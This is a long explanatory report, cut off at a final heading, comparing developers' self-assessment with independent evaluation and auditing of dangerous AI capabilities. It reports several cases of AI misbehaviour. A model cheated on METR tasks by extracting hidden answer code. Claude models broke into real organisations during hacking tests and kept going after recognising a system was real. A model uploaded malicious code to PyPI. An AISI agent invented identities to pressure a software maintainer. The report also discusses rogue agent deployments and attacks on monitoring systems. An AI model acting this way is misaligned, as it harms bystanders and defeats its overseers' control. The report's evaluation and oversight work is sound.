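# Developer self-assessment and independent third-party evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities

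## How dangerous capabilities are tested and who tests them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, practice self-assessment, meaning they run these tests on their own models and decide for themselves whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Outside evaluators, meaning any organization other than the developer, include nonprofits, companies and government bodies. They test many of the same models or review the developer's reasoning. A few laws have begun to require outside evaluation, but developers still arrange most of it voluntarily and largely on their own terms.

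Dangerous capability tests measure what a model is able to do, whether or not it would normally do it. A model may refuse nearly everyone who asks for help with a pathogen and still have the knowledge, which someone could use by getting past the refusals or stealing the model. Evaluators also study what models are inclined to do, such as whether they deceive users, and the same report often includes both kinds of result.

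### From a threat to a decision

Testing a model for a dangerous capability and deciding how to respond takes six steps: choosing a threat, building tasks, drawing out the model's ability, scoring it, comparing the score with a threshold, and choosing safeguards. Nearly all of this work requires judgment, and developers and outsiders can disagree at any step. Biological weapons are a convenient example because Anthropic published a judgment about them with Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026.

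Choosing a threat means describing a route to harm: who the attacker is, what holds that person back today, and what a model would supply. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote about a year into its work, treats this as a precondition for everything else, since nobody can estimate risk from test results without knowing how an ability leads to damage. Developers record their choices in a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due) and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them.

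Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of a known kind. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic chose these definitions, and a company that assumed a different attacker would need different tests.

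Nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone start a pandemic, so evaluators use proxy tests. UK AISI uses several kinds, which differ considerably in the time and effort they take. The quickest are sets of questions that software can mark. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In computer security, the goal is often to find a "flag" hidden in a target machine. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies, which take the most time, compare how well people do a harmless but related task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute plans to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and move on to the slower methods, which can take several weeks, when the early results look worrying. It did not know how reliably the quick tests identify the models that need the slow ones. Experts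 also have to judge how well a proxy test represents the real danger.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that gets one plain request may fail at a task it could manage with better instructions, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. Safeguards also hide some of a model's ability, so evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, harmful or not. They may also ask for the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers, because it can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators also need to know which checkpoint, or saved version from training, they are testing, because an early one can be weaker than the model the public eventually gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies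 about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because a failing score doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator has not yet found a way to bring it out. UK AISI admitted that its methods had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the most a motivated attacker might get from a model. Evaluators can also err in the other direction. Tuning a model on the final test tasks will overstate what it can do, so the institute keeps the tuning and test tasks separate.

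Some tasks can be scored objectively, since the model either finds the flag or does not, but other results can depend heavily on a single scoring rule. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheats as successes raised it above 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. In November METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported more broadly, in *AI R&D-relevant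 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR nevertheless reached a judgment on GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it did not believe that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Comparing results with a threshold tends to require this kind of judgment, because the results are numbers and companies write their thresholds largely in ordinary language. The UK institute hopes eventually to specify in advance which results would mean that a model had crossed each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and it looks for a strong overall argument instead.

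In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as over the lower biological threshold and under the higher one. It reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. The judgment about Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the one about Mythos 5.1, and an error in the earlier judgment would carry over.

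The remaining decision is which safeguards to apply. Anthropic's framework ties the lower threshold to safeguards that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around the protections, and security measures. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to stop its classifiers from blocking harmless requests. Test scores cannot determine how many false alarms customers should tolerate in the meantime.

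Developers publish these judgments in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests and their results. A risk report comes out periodically and presents an argument about the risk from a company's models as a group. Anthropic uses its risk reports to explain how the models' abilities, the threats and the protections fit together, how much risk remains, and whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The public version omits some sensitive details. Each kind of document draws on the other. For example, in the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic relied on its August 2026 risk report for the finding that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

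### Who does the testing

The companies formally base their decisions on the work of their own teams. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the tests the company runs under its framework.

The outside evaluator METR tests what models can do on their own over long tasks, especially whether they could speed up AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and works against them. Its *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. SecureBio, another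 nonprofit, works on biological risk and runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that OpenAI counts among its outside evaluations. Commercial firms also evaluate models, including the security company Irregular, which published an assessment of GPT-5. The evaluators vary by model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design.

Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can contribute national security expertise, which is useful when the threat model depends on secret information about weapons or attackers. UK AISI described outside evaluations as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. It did not present its results as certifying that a model is safe, because it thought the science was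 too young for that.

### Three kinds of outside work

When a company reports that outsiders examined its model, the company may mean that they tested the model, reviewed the company's argument about it, or worked inside the company for a time.

Evaluators usually test the model itself, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that they have typically done so through an API, a remote connection that lets other software use the model. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR stressed that it was not checking compliance with any threshold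 in Anthropic's policies. In the system card, Anthropic nonetheless cites external testing as consistent with its own finding on AI research. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think the test covered more than it did.

It can make sense for outsiders to review a developer's argument when they could not easily repeat its experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in the worst case. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it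 declined the others. METR took part in that review and has also examined Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, has been able to request these reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewer.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders spend weeks or months inside a company with access to its internal records, systems or staff. This lets them examine things they could not see through an API, such as whether the company's monitoring would catch one of its own AI agents misbehaving. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a six-week assessment at OpenAI that starts in early December 2026. Its staff will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the way a task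 is scored instead of doing the task). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from past training and test runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more, and Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

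Some projects mix these methods. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and combined the results with non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI. It assessed the companies rather than a particular release. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down.

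### From ARC Evals to embedded assessment

These arrangements are recent. In March 2023 ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, published its evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude. Anthropic issued its first safety framework that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the framework matched levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The UK institute started building its team in November 2023, and within about a year it had tested several models before release and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. ARC Evals became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary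 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for risks that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally.

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's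 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo plans to have six people on the project for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). AI safety researchers told reporters that week that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

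## The case for developers judging their own models

People who think developers should judge their own models want a company's own teams to run the main tests and decide what the results mean, with outsiders adding to that work where they can help. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, sets out this position in detail. It says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes, and it credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and of how they developed them.

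### Knowledge, timing and cost

A developer's advantage is probably greatest in elicitation. Its staff know how they trained the model, and they can use versions without safeguards, train it further, and keep trying when a first attempt fails. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that some elicitation methods need repeated trials on one particular model, so the person who designs such a test may need as much access as the person who runs it. The paper also notes that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, for example, was a test that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat.

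A developer can also test at any point in training, including on models that the public never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Staff used both heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. An outside evaluator who tests only models about to launch would miss all of these versions.

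Cost and speed also favour the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues list low cost and high expertise as the advantages of having companies build the tests. They describe government-built tests as secure and independent but expensive. They also argue that when a threat could soon do harm and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. For a model still in training, that will usually be the developer.

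These arguments give good reasons for the developer to build tests and draw out the model's ability, but they are less persuasive for deciding whether the results cross a threshold. That decision takes less access to the model and more detachment, and a company has a conflict of interest in making it. A defender of self-assessment could reply that people misread tests they did not build, and Thurnherr and colleagues agree that interpreting a result can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. But a developer that chooses to can pass on much of that knowledge in writing.

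### What the forum wants from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions: confirming the developer's work, challenging it and supplementing it.

An outsider can confirm a developer's work by checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. The simplest way is to rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. For instance, if a developer reports that a model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider might repeat those tests. Reviewers can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a capture-the-flag exercise might reward puzzle-solving more than real hacking ability. Finally, they can examine the whole argument from the evidence to the release decision, looking for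 mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The forum admits that this last kind of review is limited because it relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may not show how the safeguards perform under stress.

In what the forum calls "robustness" assessment, outsiders challenge a developer's conclusion by other methods, either choosing their own tests or attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. Outsiders who supplement the developer's work may not be checking a claim. A company might hire specialists to design a test in a field it knows little about, or bring in more people during a busy period. The forum thinks outsiders are particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where the developer may lack the data or expertise. The claim that the developer knows best is therefore weaker for bioweapons than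 for AI research.

The developer decides how to combine these functions. The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that a model near or over one might need challenging as well. But the developer's own assessment determines how far away the threshold seems, so a company that underestimates its model will also ask for less of the checking that could have exposed the mistake.

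The forum is cautious about outside assessors for two practical reasons. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and there are no technical standards for this kind of evaluation, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The shortage of capable assessors supports relying on developers for now. The lack of standards is a weaker reason, because it also makes different developers' results hard to compare.

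The forum concedes that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, including errors in how the original team implemented a test, biased scoring, and results that change with small differences in wording. It also says that outsiders seldom replicate a test completely, because they need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, the work takes time and computing power, and some techniques depend on company secrets. Even when outsiders have everything they need, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

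### Keeping secrets

Developers have reason to keep some information private because it could help attackers, and other information, such as details of training and computing power, because it could help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work.

The amount a company withholds can vary a lot. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic redacted nothing from a lighter review by three METR staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's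 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal risk report.

Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish but a weaker reason to exclude outside evaluators, who can read confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in October 2026. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest having outsiders work on the company's own servers as another safeguard. The remaining security concern is that each additional organisation with access to secrets gives thieves another target.

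METR's experience in 2026 shows that this worry is realistic. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, an attacker got into a cloud server where a METR researcher was running AI agents. The researcher's app, written with AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check. The attacker asked an agent to reveal its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and ran up about $600,000 of usage on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally involve heavy usage and partly because the developer had provided the usage free, so there was no spending limit.

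In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive ones. The hackers tried the viewer in passing and, as far as METR can tell, did not find the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

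METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident and calls both near-misses. Its precautions worked in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May, anyone who discovered the bug could have reached sensitive material. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

### Accidents during outside testing

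Tests can also harm people who are not involved in them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. The security company Irregular had built the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access.

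In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

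Other developers had similar trouble with Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had attacked a real website during one of these tests, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. According to a news report that Willison (2026) quoted, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May. The news report also mentions a case at Meta. When several developers use the same supplier, one faulty setup can affect them all.

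The British government's testers at AISI also had an accident, which the institute describes in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. That person refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of this quickly enough as models improved.

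Developers' own tests carry the same danger as outside testing. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, happened during one of the company's own model evaluations. The Irregular cases are also hard to count against outside judgment, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and had the transcripts. Irregular supplied the environment, which is the kind of supplementary work the forum wants outsiders to do. Anthropic said that checks on both sides could have prevented the incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

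The developer's knowledge of its own model also did not lead to early detection. Anthropic started searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the earliest of the three incidents was about three months old. In a letter from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed. The company found those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. UK AISI's security team noticed its own incident about three days after it began and contained it within roughly an hour.

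### Findings against the developer's interest

A developer's expertise is of little use to the public if the company hides bad news, but defenders of self-assessment can point to several cases in which companies published findings that made them look worse. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that Anthropic's argument pointed to a "very low" risk, but that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

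In the same report, Anthropic also admitted to an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed before, and retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. In February, Anthropic had reported that two of its models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in certain tests of computer use, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

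Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. His approval depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot tell from published admissions whether it has done so, because they do not see what was left out, but outside review can help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

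The consequences of an admission for the company also matter. Anthropic's new rating was still "low", and the company did not slow its development broadly. OpenAI did slow the release of its Astra model that month because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios. That decision is better evidence that a company's own judgment can restrain it.

### The 2024 exchange about auditing

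In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee called third-party auditing "a fabricated option", arguing that no third party could yet fully audit the company's safety decisions. The employee added that Anthropic had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and to help new evaluators get started. Another participant replied that METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could provide it and let METR publish its findings.

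METR agreed that it was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. But it considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. This was especially true of work that took less of its time, such as reviewing a company's testing plans or placing an employee inside the company to observe.

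Both kinds of work have since happened. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) included METR's independent review alongside the company's own assessment. In October 2026, after the March test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That month Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a METR team, which has six people according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

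This history mostly supports METR's side of the exchange, because useful work followed once companies opened up. But evaluators' capacity also grew, so the effects of access and capacity are hard to separate. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Anthropic now also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The employee's doubt about a full audit still has some merit, because METR's two reviews of the August 2026 risk report covered misalignment and automated research but left out the section on biological and chemical weapons.

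## The case for independent evaluators

People who want independent evaluators can accept that a developer knows its model best and still object to the developer deciding whether that model has crossed a capability threshold. A company that finds its model over the threshold may have to delay a launch, tighten its security, or add classifiers that block some paying customers along with attackers. It faces none of these immediate consequences if it finds the model below the threshold. An outside evaluator doesn't bear them in either case, so it has less reason to prefer one answer.

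### How the conflict of interest works

This can change a decision even when nobody lies. Suppose a team thinks there is a probability p that its model is over a threshold. Let C be the loss from adding safeguards the model does not need, and H the harm from leaving out safeguards it does need. Someone who cared equally about both would add the safeguards whenever p × H was greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently whenever p was above C / (C + H). If H is 19 times C, the cutoff is 5%.

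But the company bears all of C and only a share, s, of H, because most of the harm falls on strangers. The cutoff that minimises the company's own expected losses is C / (C + sH), which is about 34% if s is one tenth. At a probability of 20%, the company and the public would therefore want different decisions. Real teams don't calculate like this, and many of their members care a great deal about strangers, so the numbers show only the direction of the pressure. An outsider who bears none of C could err in the other direction and demand expensive safeguards against tiny risks.

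This pressure can easily affect elicitation, because the team decides when to stop. A team whose model scores low already has a result it can use, so it may stop there. If the model scores high, the team has a reason to check whether the test questions leaked into the training data or the scoring was too generous. These checks are good practice, but a team that scrutinizes only high scores will correct overestimates of the model's capabilities and miss underestimates.

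A team can also decide what a threshold means after it has seen the score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the risk with them. AI companies write their thresholds in advance, but they use phrases such as "significantly help", which leave much of their meaning to be decided later. A team whose model beats the average virologist on a test might then decide that the right comparison is with the best virologist. There may be good arguments for that choice, but the team would probably not have looked for them if the model had scored lower.

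Ambiguous evidence leaves even more room for self-interest to affect a developer's judgment. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating, and a company with a launch date to meet would have had a reason to believe the lowest one.

Finally, the developer chooses what to publish. A company that has run ten tests can describe only the seven it considers most informative without stating anything false. Groupthink can make all of these problems worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in close-knit teams may keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together.

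### Two verdicts on the same data

Two honest teams can reach very different conclusions about a model, as a hypothetical case shows. A company's threshold is that a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The company recruits 40 novices for a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who use ordinary internet search. In a separate planning test, the model gets two of five stages right at first, and three after a week's work on its instructions. The company has these results two weeks before launch.

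The developer's team concludes that the model is under the threshold. If the model made no difference, a gap of at least this size would occur by chance about one time in three, so the study found no statistically significant help. The model also failed two stages of the planning test, and a novice who got stuck at either one would have no weapon.

An outside team concludes that nobody can rule out that the model is over the threshold. The success rate rose from 25% to 45%, but the study was small, so its results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 50 percentage points. The planning score was still rising when the developer stopped working on it, so another week might have brought a fourth stage.

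Neither team has misread the data. The developer's team wants proof of danger before it acts, and the outside team wants proof of safety. More data would help, but the study would have needed about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 45%. A study that large would probably have made the company miss its launch date. The teams could also have agreed on the burden of proof before the study began. Because the outside team is independent, the launch date does not influence its answer. That alone does not make the answer right, since where to put the burden of proof is partly a question of values.

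### Pressure inside the companies

Several former employees have described this kind of pressure. Of these, David Robinson worked most closely on safety reporting. He explained why he had left OpenAI in an essay published in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. Robinson spent three and a half years at the company and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

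Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A week later, he said in an interview that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

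OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This suggests that OpenAI does not always put launches first. But a clear failure is much easier to act on than the mixed results in the invented case, and Robinson's complaint was about a general lack of care.

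Departing employees had raised similar concerns before. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in early 2026, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its advertising plans, warning that the business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). She was not writing about capability tests, but her warning could apply to a safety framework too.

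This testimony is biased because the people who resign over safety are the ones who were unhappy about it. 爱范儿 reports that some online commenters thought departing staff should have to disclose how many company shares they own and have sold, because people seem to follow their conscience once they no longer need the money. But no longer needing the money could just as well explain why they feel free to talk.

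Employees who stay may have reasons to keep quiet. Around the time of Robinson's essay, OpenAI dismissed three employees whom the *Wall Street Journal* had described as alignment and safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that OpenAI had not explained what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

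The statements quoted here support the claim that people who judge a model's safety do so under pressure from launch schedules and commercial plans, though nobody quoted accuses anyone of changing a test result. This pressure makes it more tempting to stop testing early or accept a reassuring interpretation of the results.

### What an audit would verify

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out the most detailed plan for having independent evaluators, rather than developers, reach the verdict. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's work on "AGI readiness" until October 2024, according to Gizmodo. The paper has nearly 50 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that could expect more work if companies adopted the plan.

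Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use secure access to confidential information to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and to compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

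The auditors would examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. For instance, an auditor might find a company's main product well protected while a stronger internal model has fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter the week after the test. It might also guard its public service carefully but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. The paper calls such misjudgments "abstraction errors".

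Because thorough audits are expensive, the plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
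| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
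| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware and facilities, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look at how it really made its decisions, which should let them catch a developer that publishes only its favourable results. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. At AAL-4, which draws on arms control treaty verification, the auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat.

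Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the lowest level, as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, the best-known outside review of that period, among the first audits to reach AAL-1. The embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as months of work and access to internal systems. But AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme.

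The paper's fullest comparison is with financial auditing. Outside accountants routinely read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that investors rely on without seeing those records. Accountants also distinguish honest error from fraud, which take different amounts of work to find. Under the plan, as in financial auditing, evaluators would draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses them access without a good reason. That would be a big change for AI evaluators, who have usually had to accept whatever access they were given.

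The comparison with financial auditing also has weak points. Accountants check a company's books against detailed standards, but AI evaluators have very few. Financial audits have sometimes failed badly, and Brundage and colleagues link the scandals at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. The public tends to believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up rubber-stamping, and they list insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of money. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence about how well each works.

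### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

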